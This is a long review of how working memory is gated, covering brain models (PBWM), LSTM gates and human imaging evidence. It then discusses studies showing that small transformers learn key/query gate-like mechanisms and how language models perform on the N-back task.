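The plus sign means negative values count as zero. Go weights of 3 and NoGo weights of 1 give an $\alpha$ of 0.5, a fairly strong tendency to open the gate. If the weights are swapped, $\alpha$ is 0 and the gate stays shut. Training can move a stripe from one value to the other, but it can't create a stripe or a gate.

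PBWM's designers copied the brain's anatomy, so the anatomical resemblance is not evidence that networks tend to become brain-like. Behaviour that nobody built in is a more informative test. For example, Soni and Frank's networks, like people, remembered recent items better than earlier ones. In the networks, this happened because each further item brought another chance that a gate would open and overwrite or blur an old one.

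Kruijne, Bohte and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier network models had not given a biologically plausible explanation of how the brain could learn to control several independent memories. Their architecture, WorkMATe, is another design that learns its control operations.

### The gates of an LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. They were trying to make recurrent networks easier to train, and the basal ganglia played no part in the design. In its now usual form, each memory cell has a content $c$ and three gates:

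$$c(t) = f(t)\,c(t-1) + i(t)\,\tilde{c}(t)$$

$$h(t) = o(t)\,\tanh\big(c(t)\big)$$

The candidate $\tilde{c}(t)$ is the information that might enter the cell. The input gate $i$ controls how much of the candidate enters, the forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. If $f = 1 - i$, the first line is the same rule as for the door code. The original version had no forget gate. Schmidhuber, Felix Gers and Fred Cummins added it a few years later.

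Each gate computes its own value from the current input and the network's previous output:

$$i(t) = \sigma\big(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t-1) + b_i\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The designer supplies the gate's equation, and gradient descent finds $W_i$, $U_i$ and $b_i$. Much like PBWM, an LSTM has built-in gates and learns when to open and close them.

The gates also help with learning. To improve an early decision, gradient descent has to trace its effect on a later error. In the one-unit recurrent network with $W = 0.5$, this effect halves at every step and falls to about a thousandth after ten steps. In an LSTM whose forget gate stays at 1, the effect along the direct path from one cell state to the next doesn't shrink.

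Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each LSTM gate would have changed the loss, whereas PBWM's gates all learn from one reward signal, which doesn't identify the gate that caused the error. LSTM gates can also stay half open, and LSTM cells aren't wired into stripes as PBWM's units are. Engineers and neuroscientists both ended up with gates, which suggests that gating suits the problem. This is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because PBWM came later and O'Reilly and Frank knew the LSTM well enough to test their model against it.

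### Evidence for gates in people

The case for gating in people depends on showing that the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia control access to memory as well as store its contents. *Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia control access to working memory* (McNab and Klingberg, 2008) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in both regions rose before people filtered out irrelevant items. Activity in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, was an especially good predictor of how far someone stored only the relevant items. People with more of this preparatory activity also had a larger working memory. The British Psychological Society explains that the researchers measured working memory in a separate test outside the scanner.

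Brain damage provides evidence that is closer to causal. Patients with damage to the basal ganglia have trouble keeping irrelevant items out of memory, while those with damage to the right prefrontal cortex have trouble holding more than a few items. This roughly matches the division of labour in PBWM. But a stroke seldom damages only one structure, and trouble with filtering could have causes other than a damaged gate.

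Output gating is harder to isolate, because people usually store and select information in the same task. Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, separated the two by varying when participants learned which information they needed. The participants, 22 adults according to Brown University (2014), saw a number, a letter and a symbol one after another. The number indicated whether the letter, the symbol or both would matter for the answer. People could store only what they needed when the number came first, but had to store both items and then select when it came last. Trials on which both items mattered controlled for the amount held in memory.

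In an earlier session outside the scanner, people were slower when the number came last, and slowest when they also had to pick one item out of two. In the scanner, an area at the front of the premotor cortex responded more strongly to a number that came last. Its activity was also more closely coupled with that of the caudate, a part of the striatum. But the caudate was no more active overall when people had to select, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that it opens the gate. Chatham and colleagues suggest that the average signal may depend on the balance of Go and NoGo cells, which fMRI can't tell apart.

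They also looked for evidence of a gate in reaction times. A gate that sometimes opens late should delay some responses a lot and others hardly at all, so reaction times should rise steeply from a person's fastest trials to their slowest. On the trials that required selection, people with a more active caudate had a flatter rise (correlations of −0.50 and −0.51 for the two sides of the brain). Activity in the premotor area was related to average speed instead. These results fit a division in which the frontal cortex holds the rule and the striatum operates the gate. But stronger coupling between the two regions went with a steeper rise (0.45 and 0.56), which this division doesn't obviously predict. The study also had only 22 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.10 to 0.76.

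Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank asked whether input gates, output gates and movement gates work in similar ways. They recorded scalp electrical activity (EEG) during a version of the reference-back task, in which people compare each new item with an earlier one. Responses were slower whenever the demand on any of the three gates changed between trials. The effect sizes (partial eta squared, on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.78 for the input gate, 0.65 for the output gate and 0.16 for the movement gate. When two gates switched together, the delay was shorter than the sum of the separate delays, so the processes probably overlap in time. The EEG signals for the three gates also overlapped, between 410 and 470 milliseconds after the stimulus.

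These results support the idea of separate but similar control operations, but they don't show where the operations take place. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank acknowledge that EEG can't establish that circuits deep in the brain are involved. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* examined these circuits directly with an unusually powerful scanner. The right thalamus was active when people opened the gate, but the study found no clear marker of gate opening in the basal ganglia, possibly because it had fewer trials than usual.

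Other models of the same anatomy hold that the basal ganglia help to maintain memories by keeping activity circulating between cortex and thalamus throughout the delay. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions*, a 2013 review, found that the evidence didn't clearly favour gating or maintenance. Some neurons in the striatum stay active for as long as an animal has to remember something, as the maintenance view predicts, but the caudate is more active when people manipulate the contents of memory than when they only hold them, which fits gating better. Chatham and Badre (2015) were more confident in *Multiple gates on working memory*, and saw key evidence for gates on both the input and the output. The human studies show that these regions take part in controlling memory, but they are weaker evidence for the specific Go and NoGo mechanism in PBWM.

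### Is capacity limited by storage or by learning?

Soni and Frank propose that people can hold only three or four items in working memory at once because learning to manage many memories at the same time is difficult. They think a shortage of stripes is an unlikely explanation, since the prefrontal cortex contains vastly more of these clusters than three or four. If they are right, the limit comes less from the architecture than from training.

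Soni and Frank's networks performed a standard test in which a person sees several bars, each with its own colour and orientation. After a delay, a grey bar appears in one of those orientations, and the person picks the matching colour on a colour wheel. They added a chunking layer to the usual PBWM design. This layer merges a new colour with the most similar one already in memory. One stripe received the original colour and another the merged version. The merging was built in, but the networks had to learn when to use it. The control networks had two ordinary stripes.

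With two items to remember, chunking made little difference, apart from some loss of precision. With three or four, the chunking networks guessed less often. They did especially well when the untested items were similar. For instance, two shades of green could share one stripe, leaving the other stripe free for red. This benefit disappeared when the untested colours were far apart. The learned policy slightly favoured the ordinary stripe with two items, but came to favour the chunking stripe as the number of items grew.

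When given three or four items, the control networks often left a stripe empty. Suppose such a network stores two colours correctly but is asked about a third. It has to guess and is usually wrong, and the resulting dip in dopamine penalises its decisions to store the first two. After enough of these errors, the gates open less often than they should. Soni and Frank describe this as "giving up". It results from the learning rule and can happen even when there is enough space.

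To test whether storage was the problem, Soni and Frank compared control networks that had eight stripes for four items with chunking networks that had only two. The extra stripes didn't increase the number of precise answers. The eight-stripe networks tended to read out several stripes at once, 2.53 on average against 1.08 for networks with two stripes, so other colours contaminated their answers. The chunking networks were more precise, but they gave no answer on about 24 per cent of trials, against 12 per cent for the eight-stripe networks, and guessed slightly more on the rest.

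Soni and Frank explain the trouble with many stripes as a problem of credit assignment, that is, of finding out which of many decisions deserves the credit or blame for a result. If a network stores a colour in stripe 1 but reads out stripe 2, the error punishes both decisions, although the first was fine. To show how hard it is to find a good policy by accident, they calculate the chance that random gating keeps the first of $N$ items safe in one of $n$ stripes and then reads it out:

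$$P = \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{N-1} \times \frac{1}{n}$$

To succeed by luck, the network must store each of the $N-1$ later items in a different stripe from the first item, then pick the right stripe at recall. The chance of this is highest when there are as many stripes as items, and it falls quite slowly as more are added. For four items, it is 6 per cent with two stripes, 11 per cent with four and 8 per cent with eight. Soni and Frank say that the chance falls as stripes are added, which is true for a single item (50 per cent with two stripes, 33 per cent with three) but not always for four. Luck therefore explains only a small part of the difficulty with eight stripes. The network's habit of reading out several stripes at once seems to matter more, because a roughly correct answer earns a reward for every gate that was open, including those that made the answer worse.

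The balance between dopamine bursts and dips also affected performance. With two items, networks did best when bursts and dips had equally strong effects. With three or four, they did best when bursts had somewhat stronger effects, since rewards were rarer. When dips were much stronger than bursts, even the chunking networks stopped using their stripes well and lost their advantage. Soni and Frank suggest that abnormal dopamine signals could harm memory in this way in Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia, without reducing storage.

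A rival account places the limit in storage after all. According to resource theories, people have no fixed number of slots. All items draw on a common resource, for instance a limited total amount of neural activity, and each gets less as the number grows. In the simplest version, the variance of the errors is proportional to the number of items, so their typical size grows with its square root:

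$$\sigma_N = \sigma_1 \sqrt{N}$$

If the typical error is 10 degrees for one colour, it is 20 degrees for four. This explains why memory becomes gradually less precise, and with many items the errors can grow so large that they look like guesses. Some neural models also have limits on storage. In ring attractor models, each colour is a bump of activity on a ring of neurons, where nearby bumps merge and competing ones suppress each other. These models have reproduced many results from colour-wheel experiments without learning a gating policy. Soni and Frank object that these models can't keep out an irrelevant item or select one memory in response to a question, and that they merge colours whether or not it helps.

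If a shared resource sets the limit, adding colours should make memory less precise even when the colours are far apart. In the chunking networks, by contrast, precision falls mainly when similar colours merge or when the network reads out several stripes at once. Both mechanisms could operate in the same brain, and Soni and Frank present their model as a hybrid, with separate slots and something like a shared resource within each.

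The credit-assignment account has the most trouble explaining how quickly people learn the task. The networks started from random weights and trained for 50,000 trials, whereas people need only brief instructions and little or no practice. Soni and Frank suggest that people acquire a general gating policy while growing up and only adjust it to each new task. If so, their simulations are mainly a model of development. They call their explanation of limited capacity "provocative if somewhat speculative". It would gain support if long practice with feedback let people hold more unrelated items, and merging similar items couldn't explain the improvement.

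## Working-memory gates learned by a transformer

Unlike PBWM and the LSTM, the transformer that Soni and colleagues trained has no built-in gates. Anything in it that works like a gate must therefore result at least partly from training, but it is harder to tell how much the design of attention contributed.

The study has two versions. Traylor and colleagues published the first in 2024 in the peer-reviewed *Proceedings of the Annual Meeting of the Cognitive Science Society*. They analysed what had formed inside trained networks but ran no task controls. Soni and colleagues added task controls, tests on unfamiliar combinations of items and a harder task in a manuscript dated 15 April 2026. The manuscript lists no journal, so most of the evidence about where the gates came from may not yet have passed peer review.

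### The reference-back-2 task

Psychologists first developed the reference-back task for people. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the original version. On each trial, an X or an O appears in a red or a blue frame, and the person decides whether the letter matches the one in the previous red frame. The new letter becomes the reference for later trials only if its frame is red.

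That version requires only one memory. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank added a second in reference-back-2, which mixes letters with symbols such as "%". People compare each letter with the last red-framed letter and each symbol with the last red-framed symbol, so they have to update one memory without disturbing the other. The task follows the design of SIR-2, one of PBWM's original test tasks.

Traylor and colleagues turned each trial into four tokens: an instruction (Store or Ignore), a register (Reg0 or Reg1), a symbol, and the answer (same or different). A register is a named place in memory, and the two registers correspond to the two categories in the human task. On every trial, the network must output "same" if the symbol matches the register's current content and "different" if it doesn't. A Store instruction then replaces that content with the new symbol, while an Ignore instruction leaves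 it unchanged.

In the following example, the symbols are letters, register 0 starts out holding K, and register 1 starts out holding M.

| Trial | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Right answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store | 0 | A | different | A | M |
| 2 | Store | 1 | B | different | A | B |
| 3 | Ignore | 1 | A | different | A | B |
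| 4 | Ignore | 0 | A | same | A | B |
| 5 | Store | 0 | C | different | C | B |
| 6 | Ignore | 0 | A | different | C | B |
| 7 | Ignore | 0 | C | same | C | B |

On trial 3, A is in memory but in the other register. On trial 6, A was in the correct register, but C has replaced it. A network that only stored which symbols had appeared would get both trials wrong.

Some shortcuts still do fairly well. Always answering "different" is right 66 per cent of the time. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried is to answer "same" whenever an earlier Store trial had the same register and symbol. It scores 80 per cent, but fails on cases like trial 6.

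The last two columns of the table aren't part of the input, so the network has to infer what each register holds. Neither version of the paper explains how the network could get the starting contents, which it seems to need for its first answer about each register.

### The network

The transformer has only two layers, with two attention heads each, and none of the feedforward layers that ordinary transformers place between their attention layers. The team chose such a small network because it is easier to analyse. They trained it from random weights on 100,000 sequences of ten trials, going through the set 60 times, and tested it on 1,000 new sequences.

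The loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how well it predicts the next instruction or symbol. Soni and colleagues compare this to the rewards in PBWM.

In a transformer with only attention layers, information from one trial can reach a later trial only through an attention head. The architecture therefore guarantees that any selection from memory happens through attention. Training determines how the heads select, which could be by matching the symbol, matching the register, or taking the most recent item.

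### Keys as input gates and queries as output gates

Soni and colleagues first examined a single network, chosen because it answered every test item correctly. In its first layer, attention carries the instruction and the register from each trial to the position of that trial's symbol. About 86 per cent of the layer's attention stays within the trial. The vector at the symbol's position then describes the whole trial, for example "Store, register 0, C".

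The second layer computes its keys and queries from these vectors. When the network must answer, the query specifies a register, and 70.2 per cent of the attention goes to the trial on which that register last received a symbol.

Some invented numbers show how this could work on trial 7 of the example. Suppose the key of a Store trial is (1, 0, *t*) for register 0 and (0, 1, *t*) for register 1, where *t* is the trial number, and the key of an Ignore trial is (0, 0, 0). The query is (30, 0, 2) for register 0 and (0, 30, 2) for register 1. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are as follows.

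| Earlier trial | Key | Score | Score with trial 5's key changed to Ignore | Score with the query changed to register 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Store, register 0, A | (1, 0, 1) | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| 2: Store, register 1, B | (0, 1, 2) | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| 5: Store, register 0, C | (1, 0, 5) | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 4 and 6: Ignore | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symbol retrieved | | C | A | B |
| Answer for C | | same | different | different |

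Normally trial 5 has the highest score, so the head retrieves C and the answer is "same". Changing the key of trial 5 to that of an Ignore trial prevents the head from retrieving C, so it retrieves A instead. Changing the query leaves all the stored items as retrievable as before, but makes the head read from the other register.

The trained network behaved in much the same way. Keys from Ignore trials received 0.4 per cent of the second layer's attention, and keys from Store trials received 86.8 per cent. When the network was about to answer, 92.5 per cent of the attention went to trials with the right register and 3.3 per cent to trials with the wrong one.

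To test whether these patterns caused the answers, the team used path patching, a narrower form of patching that changes only what one chosen part of the network sends to another. They changed what the first layer supplied to the second layer's keys, or to its queries, and left everything else alone. They made four kinds of change:

- They switched a stored item's instruction from Store to Ignore, in its key only. Attention moved away from the item.
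- They switched a stored item's register, in its key only. Attention moved to an earlier item with the right register. The same change to an item that a later one had already replaced made no difference, as one would expect.
- They switched the register in the query. Attention left the original item, which had been getting 74.1 per cent of it, and moved to the item stored in the other register.
- They switched the instruction or the symbol in the query. Attention stayed where it was.

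The last result shows that the network searched by register, though it could have searched for earlier copies of the current symbol. Its memory is therefore role-addressable. In this network, the patches had the expected effect on every test example. Soni and colleagues conclude that keys act as input gates, determining whether an item can be found later and under which register, and that queries act as output gates.

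The patches are unlikely to have changed the answers just by breaking retrieval. The network can only output "same" or "different", and it will tend to output "different" when it fails to find a matching symbol. Broken retrieval would not reliably turn "different" into "same", because that requires finding the one symbol that matches. The team's test pairs included changes in both directions, and the attention moved to the predicted items.

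Soni and colleagues argue that keys and queries can count as separate gates even though attention always depends on both. They say that input and output gates in the brain depend on each other in the same way, because nobody can read out an item that never got into memory. They also note that the patches affected keys and queries differently.

### Not every network learned gates

The perfect network had been selected for its score, so the team trained 20 more with the same settings and different seeds. Five got every test item right, and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent.

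The team then measured how often patches to the keys and queries changed each network's answers in the expected way. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100 per cent on both tests before they were halfway through training. None of the imperfect networks got there as quickly. Many never did well on the tests, and some scored as low as 49 per cent. A network would score 0 if the patches had no effect, so 49 per cent may reflect a partial version of the mechanism, or patches that disrupted the network and happened to change its answer in the expected way.

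In many runs, the loss fell suddenly around the time the patching scores rose. Soni and colleagues interpret this as the moment the network learned to gate. They compare it to earlier work by Frank and Badre, in which people improved abruptly when they discovered a hierarchical rule. The timing shows that the mechanism wasn't there from the start, so random weights in this architecture don't produce it by themselves.

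These runs cast doubt on the paper's main theoretical claim that the demands of learning to manage a role-addressable memory are sufficient to produce gate-like mechanisms. All 20 networks had the same architecture and faced the same demands, but many scored above 94 per cent without passing the tests for gates. Soni and colleagues say it is still an open question what these networks learned instead.

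Ellie Pavlick, one of the study's two senior researchers, suggests in Brown University's *Carney researchers show that large language models can reproduce mechanisms* that there may be something "natural" about gating as a solution, and asks what pressures might make it "inevitable". "Natural" seems fair, since the networks that gated most clearly were also among the most accurate, but "inevitable" is too strong because the solution depends on the random seed.

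### Training without the need for gates

The task controls, which restrict which symbols can appear where, provide the best evidence that training matters.

In the full task, any symbol can appear in either register. In the ignore-integrated control, each register has its own set of symbols, for example A to M for register 0 and N to Z for register 1, and Ignore trials use symbols from both sets. The network still has to tell Store from Ignore, because the same symbol can come with either instruction, but it no longer needs the register label, because the symbol identifies the register.

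The ignore-separated control, also called the split-set control, goes further by giving Ignore trials a third set of symbols. The network can learn which symbols never matter, and it doesn't need to attend to the instruction either.

O'Reilly and Frank had tested PBWM with the same contrasts. Their model had a clear advantage over other recurrent networks when the registers shared their symbols, and a much smaller advantage when they didn't. Soni and colleagues predicted that transformers would learn gates only under the conditions in which gates had helped PBWM.

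They also trained networks on the full task while keeping some symbols out of one register or the other. Every symbol still appeared in training. They then tested the networks on the pairs of register and symbol that had been left out.

| Training task | Input gate | Output gate | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | learned | learned | 99.7% | 99.8% |
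| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | learned | learned | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Ignore-integrated | learned | not learned | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Ignore-separated (split-set) | not learned | not learned | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The gates appeared as predicted. The architecture was the same throughout, so the difference in gating must come from the training task. The ignore-integrated result is especially useful because the input gate formed without the output gate. If the controls had only made the task easier in general, there would be no obvious reason for only one gate to form.

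The team included the 60 per cent condition because the control networks had seen fewer symbols in each register, which might alone have explained their poor results on unseen pairs. Each register had 49 symbols in training with 5 per cent held out, 35 with 60 per cent held out, and 25 in the ignore-integrated control. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell only to 95.3 per cent with 35 symbols, so having fewer symbols probably doesn't explain the control's fall to 77.2 per cent with 25.

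These conditions can also be read as points on one scale, the percentage of symbols held out, meaning restricted to one register. In the ignore-integrated control, that percentage is 100. Networks learned output gates when 60 per cent of the symbols were held out, but not when all of them were. So a moderate number of symbols that appear in both registers seems to be enough to make the register label worth using, though the minimum is unknown.

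The results for unseen pairs fit the theory less well than the results for gates. The full-task networks clearly generalised best, but among the controls, networks with more gates didn't always generalise better. The ignore-separated networks learned neither gate, but they did better on unseen pairs than the ignore-integrated networks, which had learned one. The ignore-separated networks also did better on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. Soni and colleagues suggest that these networks had memorised so much that any sequence containing an unfamiliar pair disrupted their performance, and they leave the rest to future work.

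The ignore-separated control removes the need for gates, but it also removes the need for memory on about half of the trials. An ignored symbol comes from a set that is never stored, so it can never match the content of a register, and the right answer on every Ignore trial is "different".

The patching test for output gates may also be too narrow. It changes the register label and checks whether the network then reads from the other register. But a network trained on one of the controls can retrieve the last stored symbol from the same set as the current one without using the label. Such a network would fail the test even though it selects from memory by role, with the symbol as its cue. The test also gives it inputs that never occurred in its training, such as a register 0 label next to a register 1 symbol. The controls therefore show that the task determines whether the network learns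 to use the register label, but they are weaker evidence that the control networks contain nothing like an output gate.

### Three registers

Soni and Frank attribute the limits of human working memory to the difficulty of learning to manage several items. A transformer is useful for testing a version of this idea because it has enough storage for sequences like these. Soni and colleagues therefore predicted that adding a third register would still cause difficulty.

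Networks trained on three registers from the start scored about 95 per cent, two or three percentage points below the average for two registers, and training them for twice as long made no real difference. Other networks learned the two-register task first, with 22 seeds in each condition. These passed 95 per cent on the three-register task within the first few epochs and scored highest on the tests for gates. Networks that first learned the split-set task benefited much less, presumably from having learned basic things such as what the symbols are.

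This is good evidence that the difficulty was in learning the task. The networks that did well had the same architecture as the ones that didn't, so the architecture could handle three registers, but ordinary training often failed to produce a network that did. Extra practice doesn't explain the benefit, because longer training on three registers hadn't helped.

It is much less certain that this is the same difficulty people have. Soni and colleagues call it a credit assignment problem, as in PBWM. But backpropagation does identify which weights contributed to an error, which PBWM's reward signal can't do for its gates. The transformer may be getting stuck for another reason, for example because a partial solution based on shortcuts already scores so well that little error remains to push the network towards a better one. A drop from about 98 to 95 per cent also isn't much like the human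 limit of three or four items.

The transformers generally scored lower on input gating than on output gating, whereas Soni and colleagues cite evidence that output gating is harder for people to learn.

### What attention's design contributes

Soni and colleagues use the task controls to argue that multiplication alone doesn't make a role-addressable gate. Like an LSTM's gates, an attention head multiplies stored content by numbers between 0 and 1, so one could object that attention is a gate by definition. But the split-set networks performed all the same multiplications and didn't learn to gate by instruction or register.

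This result is convincing evidence against the claim that attention always produces such gates, but attention could still make them unusually easy to learn when a task calls for them. Soni and colleagues reason that if gates come from the demands of the task, and not from a bias in the architecture, they should appear only when the task requires them. But an architecture with a strong bias towards gates could produce the same pattern, because the bias would have little effect on a task that the network can solve more simply. The result fits an interaction between architecture and training, and is compatible with a large contribution from either.

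Both versions of the paper give the architecture a good deal of credit. Traylor and colleagues argue that separate keys and queries let a transformer distinguish writing to memory from reading from it, and Soni and colleagues write that transformers have good inductive biases for learning role-addressable gating. But neither version measures how much the architecture contributes, because they trained only one architecture and had no other to compare it with.

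Some older evidence suggests that the contribution could be large. According to Brown University, most of the other networks that O'Reilly and Frank tested in 2006 did much worse than PBWM on tasks of this kind. Only the LSTM, the one other network with gates, sometimes did as well. But PBWM also used a different learning rule, which complicates the comparison, and the poor results of the networks without gates don't show that a network can solve these tasks without them.

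A better comparison would be to train several architectures on the full task and on the controls, all by backpropagation and to the same accuracy. Obvious choices are a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, and a transformer that computes its keys and queries with the same matrix, to test whether keeping the two separate matters. Recurrent networks have no keys to patch, so the researchers would need a test that works for every architecture, such as changing the instruction or the register in the network's stored state and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. If the recurrent networks learned role-addressable gates about as readily as the transformer, the gates would be due mostly to the task. If they reached the same accuracy in some other way, attention's design would matter more than the present results can show.

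### How closely the transformer matches the brain model

Unlike PBWM's gates, the transformer's gates don't erase old information. On trial 5 of the example, a PBWM stripe would replace A with C, while the transformer keeps both. If the key for C is changed to mark it as Ignore, as in the patching experiments, the transformer retrieves A again. Ignored items also stay in the context, but their keys make them hard to retrieve.

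In PBWM, the input gate both admits new content and removes the old. In the transformer, the keys control the admission of new content, but old items remain stored, so the head has to pick the latest item under a register at retrieval. In the invented example, it did this using the trial number in the key. The real network receives information about each token's position and presumably uses it in a similar way, but the patching experiments don't show how.

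Pavlick told Brown University that the result is exciting partly because a language model could use strategies that no human could, such as memorising everything verbatim. The small transformer does have everything available verbatim, and it learned a good way to look things up. It therefore resembles human working memory in how it selects information but not in how it keeps or discards it, which is a narrower resemblance than the word "gate" suggests. Researchers have also compared the same keys and values with episodic memory, the memory for particular past events, where keeping everything is less of a drawback. Soni and colleagues reply that working memory has to track the current content of each register without interference from its history, and their task does require this.

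The study does not compare the transformers' behaviour with people's. A transformer does the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no reaction times to compare with the delays that Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank measured in people. Researchers could still test whether the errors that 15 of the networks made cluster on the trials that people find hard. Without such a comparison, the match is between a transformer and a computational model of the brain, on a task that researchers designed to show that model's strengths.

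The experiments also do not show that large language models use gates like these. Michael Frank suggested to Brown University that when someone corrects ChatGPT, the model may use something like input gating to take in the correction and output gating to use it in later answers. Neither version of the paper tests this or includes a larger transformer. A network with feedforward layers and many more heads would have more ways to solve the task, and ordinary text seldom contains register labels.

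The mechanism may not always be reliable. Traylor and colleagues point to flip-flop language modelling, a similar task with one register, two symbols and long sequences. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that similar transformers could learn this task but had difficulty with sequences unlike those in training. The later tests on unseen pairs address only part of this problem, because they use familiar symbols and don't vary the length of the sequences. Soni and colleagues expect gates to form on other working-memory tasks too, but have so far tested only one. They name the n-back task, in which people compare each item with the one a fixed number of steps earlier, as one still to try.

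## The N-back task in language models and in people

Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, so testing their memory can show whether a human-like limit appears without training on the test. Many researchers use the N-back task, which Soni and colleagues had not yet tried on their transformer. A person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. A short 2-back sequence might run as follows.

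| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Right answer | Other recent copy of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | none | no match | none |
| 2 | K | none | no match | none |
| 3 | T | T | match | none |
| 4 | R | K | no match | none |
| 5 | K | T | no match | three back |
| 6 | K | R | no match | one back |

The letters at positions 5 and 6 are lures, because each repeats a letter from a nearby but wrong position. People do worse as N grows, and most of their false alarms (reports of a match that isn't there) occur on lures. Someone who reports a match at position 5 has remembered the earlier K but misremembered its position.

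Like people, language models do worse as N grows and make errors on lures. In people, the decline could be due to forgetting, but a transformer can still attend to every earlier letter.

### Whether the models understand the task

One possibility is that the models are doing a different task. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) concluded from GPT-3.5's falling scores that it could hold about three items in working memory. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested this interpretation on eight models, including GPT-3.5. After each letter, the model had to write down the current letter and the letter N back before calling them identical or different. A wrong answer showed which letter the model had used.

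All eight models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, the four weakest retrieved the right letter at most 15 per cent of the time, and the weakest almost always named the previous letter, as if it were still doing 1-back. GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B were right about half the time. Models at this level tended to start with the correct task and drift towards an easier one. When Hu and Lewis gave Gemma a history of 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep giving them, so early errors probably led to later ones.

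The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved the right letter 99 per cent of the time at 2-back and 57 per cent at 10-back. Worked examples of the easier versions raised the 10-back figure to 72 per cent. GPT-3.5's scores are therefore poor evidence that its capacity is three items. But misunderstanding the task doesn't easily explain Llama's gradual decline, since up to 9-back it gave the highest probability to answers that fitted the correct N.

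### Imprecise attention or interference

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that attention itself causes the decline. Softmax weights add up to 1, so positions compete for them. Call the letter N back the target, and suppose its score is at least $\Delta$ higher than the score of each of $K$ other positions. Then

$$\text{weight on the target} \geq \frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}$$

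With two competitors, a lead of 1 guarantees the target 58 per cent of the attention, but with twenty competitors even a lead of 3 guarantees only 50 per cent. On the precision account, a model with imprecise attention would read partly from the K three back at position 5 of the example, instead of only from the T two back, and might report a match.

The evidence came from very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, which Gong and Zhang trained from scratch on N-back. During training, attention became concentrated on the position N steps back. At larger N, attention was more spread out and accuracy was lower. This is a correlation, and most of the networks with more layers or heads scored above 95 per cent, so it was unclear whether the explanation applied to large models. The Llama results also fit the explanation badly, because no head in Llama 3.1 70B put more than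 about 9 per cent of its attention on the right letter on average, although the model did the task very well.

On the interference account, attention finds the target, but the content of other letters disturbs the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models keep several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. Suppressing information about the stimuli improved performance, which is causal evidence for interference. But both accounts predict errors on lures, so those errors alone can't show which account is correct.

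### Testing the two accounts

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested these explanations against each other, including one that Gong and Zhang had proposed two years earlier. The study used 15 pretrained models from three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5), with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved examples and a new sequence of 24 letters with four lures. Gong filled in the correct answers to earlier letters so that a model couldn't drift by copying its own mistakes. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and N, the correct rule best described the model's answers. The exceptions were all smaller models at N of 4 or more.

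The main measure was sensitivity, or $d'$, which psychologists also use for people:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of real matches that a model reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1.

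A model with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms has a $d'$ of 2. A more cautious model with 50 per cent hits and 2.3 per cent false alarms also has a $d'$ of 2. It reports fewer matches but is just as good at telling matches from non-matches. Accuracy can be misleading. If a third of the letters are matches, a model that ignores the letters and answers "match" at random 10 per cent of the time will be right 63 per cent of the time, but its $d'$ is 0.

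The median $d'$ of the 15 models fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models reported a match on a median of 79 per cent of lures from neighbouring positions, but on only 4 per cent of other non-matches.

### Where attention goes when the models err

If the precision account is right, attention should be in the wrong place when a model makes an error. To check this, Gong used patching to find the five heads that mattered most in each model. Gong counted these heads as locating the target if they gave it at least as much attention as either neighbouring position.

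On missed matches, the attention heads usually attended to the right item. The median share of misses in which they attended elsewhere was 16 per cent at 2-back, 7 per cent at 3-back and 8 per cent at 4-back. In some of the remaining misses, the heads' outputs already pointed to the wrong answer, while in others they pointed to the right one but later layers lost it.

The claim does not hold in the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, where attention was off target on 68 per cent of misses at 2-back and 51 per cent at 3-back. The medians do not show this exception, which occurs in the model closest in size to those people use today. The selected heads also mattered less in this model, which may have located the target with other heads.

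Lure errors, which most resemble human errors, show a different pattern. On 91 to 96 per cent of lure false alarms, a neighbouring position received more attention than the target. Gong explains that the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on a lure trial the copy is in the wrong place. Attention was also off target on about 75 per cent of the non-matches that the models answered correctly. A model can therefore attend to the wrong position without making an error, provided it can use the copy's position to reject it as a match.

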